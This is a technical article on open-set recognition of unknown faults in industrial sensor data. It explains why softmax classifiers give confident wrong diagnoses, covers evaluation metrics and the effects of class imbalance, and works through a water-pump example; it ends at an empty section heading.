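# Open-set recognition of unknown faults in industrial sensor time series

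## Fault classification from sensor signals and the closed-set assumption

Fault diagnosis uses measurements from a running machine to infer whether it is healthy and, if not, what is wrong with it. Plants fit pumps, motors and gearboxes with sensors for vibration, temperature, pressure or current, and engineers often interpret the signals with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new signals into classes. Most such classifiers work from a fixed list of conditions, but a machine can develop a fault that is not on the list. In open-set recognition, the classifier should still recognise the listed conditions and label everything else "unknown".

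A water pump has one vibration sensor and one temperature sensor. A classifier is trained on labelled signals from the pump's maintenance records, which cover three known classes: healthy, bearing fault, and misaligned shaft (the pump and motor shafts are not in line). Later, the pressure at the inlet drops and the pump begins to cavitate. Vapour bubbles form in the water and collapse against the impeller, which shakes the pump and erodes the metal. The training data has no signals labelled "cavitation", so cavitation is an unknown fault for this classifier.

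### From signal to class

Engineers first cut the sensor record into windows, short stretches that the classifier takes as single inputs. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) defines a window as a table of V measured variables by T time steps; for the pump, V is 2. The right length depends on the machine. *Diagnostics for Mechanical Systems with Unknown Fault Modes* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.042-second windows of bearing vibration. Each window contains about 500 readings at 12,000 readings per second, and covers a little more than one turn of the shaft at the motor's speed of roughly 1,750 revolutions per minute.

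The next step is to scale the readings, usually by subtracting each sensor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without scaling, a temperature that might stay around 60 degrees would dominate a vibration signal that varies by fractions of a unit around zero. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, warn that these statistics must come from the training data alone, because statistics from the whole dataset give the classifier information about the test data and inflate its score. In an open-set experiment, this mistake also lets data from the supposedly unknown fault affect how the inputs are scaled.

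The scaled window then passes through the layers of a neural network, which condense it into a vector of numbers, the features. A final layer turns the features into one raw output per known class. These outputs are the logits, written o_1 to o_k for k classes, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(o_c) / [exp(o_1) + … + exp(o_k)]

Suppose a healthy window produces logits of 5.0 for healthy, 1.0 for bearing fault and 0.5 for misaligned shaft. The softmax gives 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the classifier reports "healthy". A window recorded during cavitation, which is not one of the three classes, produces logits of 0.2, 3.1 and 0.4. The probabilities are 0.05, 0.89 and 0.06, so the maintenance team is told there is a bearing fault with 89% confidence.

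Nothing has malfunctioned here. The three probabilities must sum to one, and they cover only the three known classes, so the formula leaves no share for "none of these". Even an output of one third each would only express indecision among healthy, bearing fault and misalignment. The softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. Subtract 10 from all three cavitation logits and the probabilities stay exactly the same, so a window with weak evidence for every class can come out looking like a clear bearing fault. (For a common family of networks there is even a proof that confidence can approach certainty far from the training data.)

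Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the premise behind this design the closed-set assumption, meaning that the classes in the data are fixed in advance and no others exist. The assumption is standard in machine diagnosis. According to Vieira and colleagues, the predominant approach to bearings merges detecting a fault with identifying it by treating "healthy" as one more class. They prefer a separate yes-or-no output for each fault, which lets a classifier report two faults at once. The outputs then no longer have to sum to one, but this does not by itself solve the pump's problem. Their scheme treats a machine as healthy when every output is no, so cavitation that triggered neither the bearing output nor the misalignment output would pass as healthy.

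### The open-set problem

Li and colleagues define the open-set alternative formally. The training set consists of windows labeled 1 to k, where one label means healthy and the other k − 1 are known faults. The test set contains windows labeled 1 to k + u, where the u additional classes are faults that never occurred in training. The task is to learn, from the training set alone, a rule that classifies windows from the first k classes correctly and rejects windows from the other u. For the pump, k is 3 and u is 1, though the classifier's builder doesn't know u. Most solutions keep the ordinary classifier and add a rejection score, which is higher the less a window resembles the known classes. They label a window "unknown" if its score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise assign it the most probable known class.

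Plants cannot simply collect examples of every fault. Song and colleagues point to new designs that have not run long enough to fail in many ways, older machines that now work under changed conditions, and safety-critical equipment whose operators take care that it rarely fails. Li and colleagues add that historical data tend to miss rare faults in particular. For example, a pump that has always had ample inlet pressure will have no record of cavitation, no matter how many years of data its owner keeps.

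The open-set problem came to machine diagnosis from computer vision. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the first formal definition, although researchers in face recognition had already worked on identification with strangers in the test set. Their starting point was geometrical. A linear classifier that separates dogs from other known animals draws a plane through the feature space, and everything on one side counts as "dog", including points very far from any dog in the training set. They called the region far from all known data open space, and defined open space risk as the part of the "dog" region that lies in open space, divided by the whole of the "dog" region:

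R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. Open-set recognition finds the f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ is its weight. Reducing one term tends to increase the other. If the "bearing fault" region shrinks tightly around the recorded bearing faults, cavitation will probably fall outside it, but so will new bearing faults that differ slightly from the recorded ones.

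Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is. When the classes to be recognised are the same as those in training, it equals 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes)). The pump with one unknown fault scores 1 − √(6/7), or about 7%, and with five unknown faults it would score 26%. The measure counts only classes and doesn't reflect whether cavitation resembles a bearing fault, which matters at least as much. It also can't be computed outside an experiment, because the number of unknown faults isn't known.

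### Neighbouring tasks

Several other tasks sound like open-set recognition, and the literature often mixes up their names. *Anomaly detection* determines only whether a window is normal. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that it does not sort the normal data into classes. An anomaly detector that defines normal as healthy operation of the pump should raise the same alarm for cavitation and for a worn bearing, so the team would not learn whether they have seen the fault before.

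Classification with a reject option comes closer because the classifier can withhold a label. But *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) points out that this method still rests on the closed-set assumption, since it rejects a window when confidence is low because the window might belong to either of two known classes. A pump window that scores 0.48 for bearing fault and 0.47 for misalignment would be sent to a human, but the cavitation window would still be given a known label because it scores 0.89.

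*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs that differ from the training data, but the term has a broad and a narrow sense. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. Running the healthy pump faster than in any of the records causes covariate shift, while cavitation, as a new class, is semantic shift. In the broad sense, out-of-distribution detection should flag both. In the narrow sense, which *COOkeD* (2025) adopts, known classes under changed conditions still count as in-distribution, so the task is almost the same as open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues call the narrow sense mainstream, but accept that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging it can be right to reject anything that departs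 from the training data.

The ideal answers for four pump windows show where the tasks part:

| Window | Closed-set classifier | Anomaly detection | Out-of-distribution detection (broad sense) | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, usual speed | Healthy | Normal | Familiar | Healthy |
| Bearing fault, usual speed | Bearing fault | Abnormal | Familiar | Bearing fault |
| Cavitation, usual speed | No correct answer available | Abnormal | Unfamiliar | Unknown |
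| Healthy, new speed | Healthy | Normal | Unfamiliar | Healthy |

The last row causes the most trouble in practice, because a rejection score usually responds to any unfamiliar window, regardless of the cause. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports that methods from both fields that did well on one field's image benchmarks tended to do well on the other's. This makes it easier to borrow methods, but it is also a reason to check how a borrowed method behaves when the pump only speeds up.

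A system that does one task well may do another poorly. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, scored the tasks separately. On the first test set, the system detected all the out-of-distribution cases, with 1% false positives, but missed 31% of the faults.

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on nine in ten of the windows to which it gives 90% confidence. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the cavitation window's 0.89 for bearing fault falls to 0.67, but the answer is still "bearing fault". Engineers normally choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on the known classes, but this can't fix the classifier's confidence on cavitation, where every answer is wrong. Calibration does not carry over reliably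 even to altered versions of known classes. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the researchers corrupted the test data more severely.

### Errors and how to measure them

Song and colleagues distinguish three errors. The classifier may mistake one known class for another, such as a misaligned shaft for a bearing fault. It may assign an unknown fault to a known class (a missed unknown), or report a window of a known class as unknown (a false rejection). The first two can send a crew out with the wrong parts, and the third leads to an unnecessary investigation. Missed unknowns also differ in their consequences. Labeling cavitation as a bearing fault at least gets someone to open the pump, whereas labeling it as healthy sends no one. The usual measures do not distinguish between these two cases.

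*Open-set accuracy* is the share of all windows classified correctly, where the correct answer for an unknown fault is "unknown". It depends heavily on the proportion of windows that contain unknown faults. If a test set has 990 windows of known classes and 10 of cavitation, an unknown fault, a closed-set classifier that is perfect on the known classes scores 99% but misses every cavitation window. It is therefore better to report results for the known and unknown groups separately as well. *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) does this for ultrasonic welding. With a damaged tool as the unknown, the method reached 96% overall, with 100% detection of the unknown and 94% accuracy on the known classes. If unknowns were very rare, the same performance would give about 94% overall.

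*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence. It is the probability that a random unknown window gets a higher rejection score than a random known one. If two cavitation windows score 0.9 and 0.6, and three known windows score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the cavitation window has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

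*Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) studies an electronic nose (an array of gas sensors) that identifies plant diseases. The known diseases were easy to tell apart. But for two of the diseases withheld from training, the softmax score was worse than chance (below 0.5) at separating known from unknown, which means that the network tended to be more confident about the unknown disease than about the known ones. High accuracy on the known classes therefore does not show that a classifier will detect a new one.

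AUROC ignores confusion among the known classes, and it averages over all thresholds, while a plant has to use a single one. Joint measures address the first problem by counting only known windows that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a study of brain recordings, reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a score computed from the logits. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the unknowns, only 17.5% of the known recordings were both accepted and classified correctly.

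For the second gap, researchers report the *false-positive rate at 95% detection*, which is the share of known windows the system rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown windows. This rate can look poor even when the AUROC looks good. When Song and colleagues used the largest softmax probability as a baseline score, one of their four unknown faults gave an AUROC of 0.90, but catching 95% of that fault's windows meant rejecting 69% of the known windows.

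Papers differ in which group they treat as positive, so readers need to check this when comparing such figures. Song and colleagues treat the unknown faults as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats the known samples as positive. In the latter, the false-positive rate at 95% is the share of unknowns that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of the knowns. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, labels the unknowns positive, but its 95% still refers to the known data. The seizure study sets its threshold at 95% of closed-set accuracy.

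Swapping whether known or unknown windows count as positive leaves AUROC unchanged if the score is also reversed, but it changes the false-positive rate. For the fault with the 69% figure, Song and colleagues also report that the baseline detected 68% of unknown windows when it wrongly rejected 5% of known ones. Under the opposite convention, which counts known windows as positive, the same network and data give a false-positive rate of 32%.

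## Why a trained classifier is confident about faults it has never seen

The softmax has to divide all of its probability among the known classes, but this alone doesn't explain why it assigns 89% to "bearing fault" for cavitation instead of a third to each class. Such high confidence has two separate causes. The differences between logits can grow without limit as a window gets farther from the training data, or an unknown fault can resemble a known one so closely that the network represents both in the same way. Methods that address the first cause do little about the second.

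### Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks assign some known class a confidence near 100% when the input lies far enough away in nearly any direction. These networks are built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. The proof covers networks with convolutional and residual layers and with average or max pooling, all common in vibration diagnosis.

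The proof multiplies a window x by a growing factor t, which traces a ray outward from the origin. At any point on the ray, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so it equals one affine function, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a fixed matrix and a is a fixed vector. Each on/off pattern has its own V and a and holds in its own flat-sided region of the input space. The number of regions is finite because the network has finitely many units.

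These regions are convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. A ray therefore cannot leave a region and later return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

In that last region the logits are t·Vx + a. As t increases, a stays fixed and t·Vx grows in proportion to t, so the gap between the fastest-rising logit and every other logit keeps widening. The softmax depends on the exponentials of these gaps, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

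Suppose the pump's classifier, along one such ray, produces logits of 0.8t for bearing fault, 0.2t for misaligned shaft and −0.5t for healthy, ignoring constants. Its top confidence is about 0.55 at t = 1, 0.95 at t = 5 and 0.998 at t = 10. If an unknown fault worsened so that the vibration grew in amplitude but kept its shape, the maintenance team would see the confidence in a wrong diagnosis rise, and might well take this as confirmation. Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With T = 2, the classifier reaches 0.998 at t = 20 instead of t = 10. Hein and colleagues note that a reject option doesn't help either.

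The theorem's only condition is that no two rows of V are identical within a region, so no two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and a region that violates it excludes only the rays that end there from the theorem. The theorem also does not cover directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth, but these make up a vanishingly small share of all directions.

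The result has two important limits. It applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, whereas pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and it doesn't specify how far out the confidence becomes extreme. To measure that distance, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until a normally trained network gave 99.9% confidence to some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the multiplied values back into the permitted range. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence, so a bounded input range doesn't by itself prevent overconfidence.

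### How the scaling of windows changes the picture

How far the theorem applies to sensor data depends on how the readings are scaled. Suppose engineers scale each reading with the plant's historical mean and standard deviation. If these are 0 and 1 mm/s for a vibration sensor, readings of 30 and 60 mm/s enter the network as 30 and 60. This scaling is affine, so the network combined with it is still piecewise affine. As the signal's amplitude grows, a window can then move outward along a ray until the sensor saturates.

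The alternative is to divide each window by its norm, so that every window has norm one. Faint and violent versions of the same waveform then become identical inputs, and greater amplitude can't raise the confidence. But this also removes information about how severe the vibration is, which may be what distinguishes a healthy bearing from a worn one. The network can still give a confident wrong answer for a normalized window, as happened with the noise images after Hein and colleagues forced them back into range.

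This application to sensor pipelines is an inference, since Hein and colleagues worked with images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest support. It compares layer normalisation and batch normalisation inside a network. Layer normalisation rescales each input's activations by their own statistics, which keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation uses statistics from the training data, and it keeps the logits bounded for the training set but not for test inputs arbitrarily far from it. Scaling each sensor window by its own size resembles layer normalisation, and scaling it by statistics from the plant's history resembles batch normalisation.

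### Remedies for distance

High confidence far from the data is a property of the architecture, and other classifiers don't share it. In a radial basis function network, each training example x_l contributes a bump to the logits that fades with distance:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here α_kl is the weight of example l for class k, and γ sets how quickly the bump fades. Far from all the examples every logit approaches zero, so the softmax approaches 1/K for each of K classes. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

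r² ≥ (1/γ) log[α / log(1 + Kε)]

where α is the largest total difference in weights between two classes. For the pump's three classes, with γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.4 is enough. A cavitation window beyond that distance would get roughly a third for each class, which a confidence threshold could catch. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

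Their remedy changes the training but not the architecture. In confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch is noise, and the training objective penalises high confidence in any class on these noise images. Adversarial confidence-enhanced training (ACET) searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and applies the penalty there.

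Neither method cost much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the test error was 8.87% with normal training, 8.87% with CEDA and 8.44% with ACET. The average top confidence of the three networks on other inputs was as follows:

| Input to the CIFAR-10 network | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
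| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible top confidence is 0.10, so both methods worked as designed on noise. Neither helped on photographs of a similar kind but from different classes. An unknown fault in a pump is probably more like the last row than the first, because the same sensors on the same machine record it. The theorem also applies to ACET. Hein and colleagues could still raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 99.9% by scaling up noise, although the median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

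Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unknown inputs and prove that, with it, no known class can approach a probability of 1 as an input moves outward. The extra class's logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with only positive weights. As the features grow, it eventually exceeds the logits of the known classes, which are ordinary weighted sums of the features. For ReLU networks, they also prove, under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction.

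The theorem guarantees that the extra class eventually has the largest logit, but the crossing point depends on training and can be far out. Suppose the extra logit along the pump's ray is 0.05t² − 3. At t = 10, it is 2 and the bearing-fault logit is 8, so the classifier still gives bearing fault a probability of 0.995. The extra class has the larger logit only beyond t = 19.

In tests with noise scaled up 10,000 times, the method accepted none of the far-away inputs on any of five image datasets, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones. The standard network accepted between 99.4% and 100%. On more realistic unknowns, averaged over six test sets, the standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 51.1% and the new method 6.0%. But a network with an ordinary extra class, without the squared term or any guarantee, accepted 5.7%. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from the 300,000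 auxiliary images that both extra-class methods trained on as examples of "unknown". A third method, which fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features and uses no auxiliary images, also accepted none of the far-away noise but accepted 38.0% of the realistic unknowns. To get the benefit of auxiliary data, a plant would need a large and varied stock of signals that belong to none of its known classes, and it is not obvious where these would come from.

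### Unknown faults that resemble known ones

The network is trained only to separate the known classes. Information that doesn't help with this may happen to remain in the features, but training does nothing to preserve it.

Suppose the pump's network has learned just two features. One, h, measures high-frequency vibration, which is strong in worn bearings. The other, m, measures vibration at twice the shaft speed, a common sign of misalignment. The logits are 1.5h for bearing fault, 1.5m for misaligned shaft and a constant 3 for healthy. This is enough to classify all three known classes:

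| Window | h | m | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.5 | 0.5 | Healthy | 83% |
| Bearing fault | 4 | 0.5 | Bearing fault | 95% |
| Misaligned shaft | 0.5 | 4 | Misaligned shaft | 95% |
| Cavitation (unknown) | 4 | 0.5 | Bearing fault | 95% |
| Partly blocked impeller (unknown) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Healthy | 83% |

Cavitation also produces strong high-frequency vibration, so it lands on top of the bearing faults. The raw signals differ, because a damaged bearing tends to produce impacts at regular intervals while cavitation noise is irregular. But the network never needed regularity to tell its three classes apart. The blocked impeller unbalances the shaft and adds vibration at the shaft speed itself, which neither feature measures, so it lands on the healthy windows. Once two windows have the same features, no rejection score computed from those features can separate them,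 however refined the score is. (In less clear-cut cases, the number of training examples per class also influences which known class absorbs the new fault.)

In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) use the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier confidently mistaking a new class for a similar known one. They studied it with photographs of animals and plants, using biological classification to measure similarity. In one experiment, the known classes were 745 bird species, and the unknown species covered seven levels of similarity, from close relatives of a known bird to entirely different forms of life. The best rejection score depended on how close the unknown species were to the known ones, so a ranking of methods based only on easy unknowns may not hold for harder ones.

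Their work also supports the idea that labels determine which features a network retains. Networks trained on finer labels were better at recognising unknown species, even distantly related ones. For the pump, this suggests splitting "bearing fault" into inner-ring and outer-ring damage. These produce impacts at different rates, so the network would have to represent impact timing to tell them apart, and irregular cavitation noise might then stand out. Lang and colleagues also tried to make the network favour species-specific features over those that only distinguish broad groups, such as families of birds. This improved AUROC for closely related unknowns by a relative 2% at most, a small gain for a method designed specifically for this problem.

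### The familiarity hypothesis

Confidence scores detect some unknown classes, which is surprising if networks learn so little about them. An often-cited explanation is Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as the view that these scores respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

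A network computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, many of which become active only when a pattern from the known classes is present. An unknown input usually contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer features become active and the largest logit is smaller. A threshold on that logit then rejects the input, even though the network has not identified anything new in it.

The size of the feature vectors fits this account. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) notes that the last-layer activation is usually much smaller for inputs from new classes than for the training data. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), a paper on finding unknown objects in images, also treats a large feature vector as typical of a known input, and combines the vector's length with a count of inactive units to make the signal more robust.

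This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, in which the logits of strange inputs grow without limit, because the two describe different inputs. An ordinary photograph of an unknown animal lacks the patterns of the training images but has about the same brightness range, while a window far out along a ray has an extreme amplitude. In vibration data, a violent unknown fault may lack most familiar patterns and still produce a long feature vector because its amplitude is high, at least if the scaling preserves amplitude. A score that treats a long vector as a sign of familiarity would then accept the fault as a known class.

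The hypothesis predicts several kinds of error. One is that slight deliberate changes to an image can easily raise its familiarity score, which Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed on small photographs. Another is that hiding part of a known object makes it look new. In a plant, a failed sensor might have the same effect by removing half of the evidence for a familiar bearing fault. Mechanics worry more about the reverse case: a pump with a worn bearing that also begins to cavitate still shows every familiar sign of the worn bearing, so the score stays high and the cavitation goes unreported.

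In fault diagnosis, "healthy" may mean little more than the absence of fault patterns, whereas a bird in a photograph has visible features of its own. In the two-feature pump network, the largest logit of a healthy window is 3, and a threshold low enough to accept healthy windows also accepts the blocked impeller. If a network represents health this way, a lack of familiar features is evidence for "healthy" rather than "unknown". The network would then classify some unknown faults as healthy, which is the most dangerous way to miss them. None of the image studies tests this.

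Sivaprasad and Fritz accept the hypothesis as a description of current methods but object to relying on familiarity, which they say misses anomalies for two reasons. Networks often respond to inputs well outside the training data the same way they respond to familiar inputs, as happens with cavitation in the pump example. A truly new pattern may also have no representation in the features at all, as with the blocked impeller.

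They look for novelty in the input itself. They use a B-cos network, which reduces to a single linear map for any given input, and measure the angle between this map and the input. If the two align poorly, much of the input played no part in the network's answer, and this raises the anomaly score. They add the result to an ordinary familiarity score. Across eight image benchmarks, the combination reached an average AUROC of 95.3%, against 93.8% for the best earlier method. The task was anomaly detection with one normal class at a time, which is easier than keeping several fault classes apart. Still, the approach addresses the right problem, because it can use information that the features have lost.

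### Disturbing the network's weights

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, propose another method, specifically for unknown classes that overlap with known ones. They train an ordinary classifier, make seven or nine copies and add random noise to each copy's weights. For every input, they average the copies' probabilities and compare the average with the original output, after converting each probability p to log p − log(1 − p). The score is the size of the difference.

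Zhao and colleagues found that noise changes a network's response to known inputs more than its response to unknown ones, so their method rejects windows whose response changes little. They argue that noise disrupts the structure the network has learned for the known classes, whereas the fluctuations for unknown inputs average out to zero. One might expect unknown inputs to react more strongly. Lang and colleagues, for example, took disagreement among several separately trained networks as a sign of an unknown class.

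A simpler explanation may be that the score mostly reflects how confident the undisturbed network was. On two of the three datasets, the noise had a standard deviation two or four times that of the weights in each layer, which could destroy most of what the network had learned. If the damaged copies average 0.5 for some class, an original probability of 0.999999 gives a difference of 13.8, while 0.9 gives only 2.2. Known inputs would then score higher just because the network was surer of them. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test that separates the two explanations.

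The score is only the start of their procedure. It selects the clearest unknowns from the unlabelled test data, and two further classifiers then train on these selected inputs together with the known training data. The full procedure did very well, but the score on its own did not:

| Dataset | Accuracy, weight noise alone | Accuracy, full procedure | Unknowns detected, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
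| SCADA | 71.96% | 99.96% | 100% |
| GAS | 72.96% | 95.27% | 88.74% |
| ELECTRA | 99.65% | 99.66% | 100% |

Most of the performance on SCADA and GAS therefore comes from the later classifiers, which need a batch of incoming data that already contains unknown examples. A monitoring system that must classify the first cavitation window as it arrives does not have such a batch.

The experiment also used samples of the unknown faults for tuning. Zhao and colleagues randomly chose half of the classes in each dataset as unknown, but put a fifth of the samples from these classes into the validation data. They then used validation performance to choose the number of copies, the strength of the noise and the rejection threshold. An engineer with no recordings of a fault such as cavitation couldn't use it to tune the threshold in this way.

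All three datasets come from research on cyberattacks, not machine faults, although their names suggest industrial equipment. The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) data come from *Providing SCADA Network Data Sets for Intrusion Detection Research* (Lemay and Fernandez, 2016) and contain normal and malicious network traffic recorded in a test environment with simulated electrical networks. *Industrial Control System Traffic Data Sets for Intrusion Detection Research*, the source of GAS, covers 28 attacks on two laboratory-scale control systems. GAS is the closest of the three to sensor data because it includes process measurements as well as network traffic. ELECTRA comes from *On the generation of anomaly detection datasets in industrial control systems* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2019) and contains attacks on a substation that supplies power to trains.

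A new attack may show up in the commands and addresses of network messages, which a worn bearing doesn't alter, so the results give little indication of how the method would perform on vibration windows. Even on the attack data, Zhao and colleagues found that the scores of known and unknown inputs overlapped noticeably when the classes themselves overlapped, as they do when a pump's cavitation resembles a bearing fault.

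## How scarce faults and missing labels worsen the problem

A pump may run for years between failures, so healthy windows in the training data can easily outnumber faulty ones by a hundred to one. This class imbalance biases the softmax towards "healthy". The bias has the most effect on windows that carry little evidence either way, which many unknown faults produce.

### How class frequencies enter the softmax

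Take a simpler classifier with two classes, healthy and bearing fault, and 99 healthy training windows for every faulty one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class y for a window x:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

Here P(x | y) is the likelihood that class y produces such a window, and P(y) is the share of class y in the training data. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. The average loss is lowest when the softmax outputs equal the probabilities from Bayes' rule, so an ideally trained network has the logits

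o_y = log P(x | y) + log P(y) + c

where c is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. The class frequency therefore acts as a fixed bonus. "Healthy" starts with a lead of log 99, or about 4.6, before the network has taken the window into account.

Let r be the evidence for a bearing fault, meaning the likelihood of the window under "bearing fault" divided by its likelihood under "healthy". The probability of "healthy" is then 99 / (99 + r). A window with no evidence either way has r = 1, and the classifier calls it healthy with 0.99 confidence. The table compares this with balanced training, for a rule that rejects any window with a top confidence below 0.9:

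| Evidence r | Equal class sizes | 99 healthy windows per faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 for each class: rejected | Healthy, 0.99 |
| 10 | Bearing fault, 0.91 | Healthy, 0.91 |
| 100 | Bearing fault, 0.99 | Bearing fault, 0.50: rejected |
| 1,000 | Bearing fault, 0.999 | Bearing fault, 0.91 |

Suppose cavitation produces windows with r = 10. With equal class sizes, the maintenance team gets a wrong diagnosis but still opens the pump. With the imbalance, the classifier reports that the pump is healthy, and it labels a real bearing fault as unknown even at r = 100, which is strong evidence.

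The bonus is justified for windows from the two known classes, because 99 in 100 of those with no evidence either way are healthy. The class frequencies cover only those two classes, so they don't justify the bonus for cavitation windows.

The same two errors occur in image recognition. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined three rejection methods on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. All three tended to reject known images from rare classes and to accept unknown images as members of common classes. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes the same errors and reports that methods with excellent results on balanced training data perform significantly worse on imbalanced data.

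Liu and colleagues also derive how far imbalance shifts the probability that an input belongs to any known class at all. They write the probability of class y as P(y | x, known) × P(known | x), divide by the class frequency to undo the imbalance, and sum over the classes. The result is

P_balanced(known | x) = β(x) P(known | x), with β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) P(y | x, known) / P(y)

The term γ_y(x) corrects for differences in likelihood between the balanced and imbalanced data. With K equally common classes, γ is 1/K and β is 1. If we keep γ at 1/2 for the two-class pump, a window with a 0.9 probability of bearing fault gets a β of about 45, so the original score greatly understates how familiar the window is. A window with a 0.999 probability of healthy gets a β of about 0.55, so the original score overstates its familiarity.

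A constant γ is too crude for practical use, because a β of 45 would push most probabilities above 1. Liu and colleagues therefore let a network learn γ for each input and penalise products greater than 1. The formula explains missed unknowns only if classifiers tend to assign unknown inputs to common classes, which has been observed empirically but is not part of the proof. With a constant γ, a healthy window with the same softmax output as the unknown fault also gets 0.55.

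Their remedy builds β into the training loss and trains on a large auxiliary collection of images as examples of "unknown". *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also relies on auxiliary outliers. With either method, a plant would still have to find signals to serve as outliers, the same difficulty that arose with Rashid and colleagues' extra class.

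### What reweighting and oversampling repair

The two standard remedies for imbalance are reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each faulty window, here by 99, and oversampling, which repeats each faulty window 99 times. Both make the classes count equally in training, which removes log P(y) from the ideal logits. Subtracting log P(y) from the logits after training has the same effect. The highest predicted probability for the window without evidence then drops from 0.99 to 0.50, so the rule rejects it.

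Rebalancing leads to more false alarms, because the pump is still healthy most of the time. Suppose the rebalanced classifier recognises 95% of faulty windows and mistakes 5% of healthy ones for faults. Among 10,000 windows, 100 of them faulty, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

Rebalancing also adds no information about the rare class. If all ten bearing-fault windows come from one worn bearing, 99 copies of each still describe only that bearing, and a fault in a different part of the next bearing may look unknown. Rebalancing doesn't help with the partly blocked impeller from the two-feature pump network either. Its windows had the same features as healthy ones, so they get the same value of r whatever the class weights. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier image-recognition finding that simply combining a remedy for imbalance with a general rejection method does not solve the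 problem.

Changing the type of rejection score does not avoid the scarcity problem either. *MARVEL* (2026) explains why three common types have trouble with rare classes. Confidence scores are unreliable for these classes. Methods that suppress unusually high activations apply one rule to the whole network and may remove the weak signals that represent a rare class. Distance-based scores depend on locating each class in the feature space, but a rare class has only a few scattered points there, and these tend to be shifted towards the common classes.

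### How many faulty examples are enough

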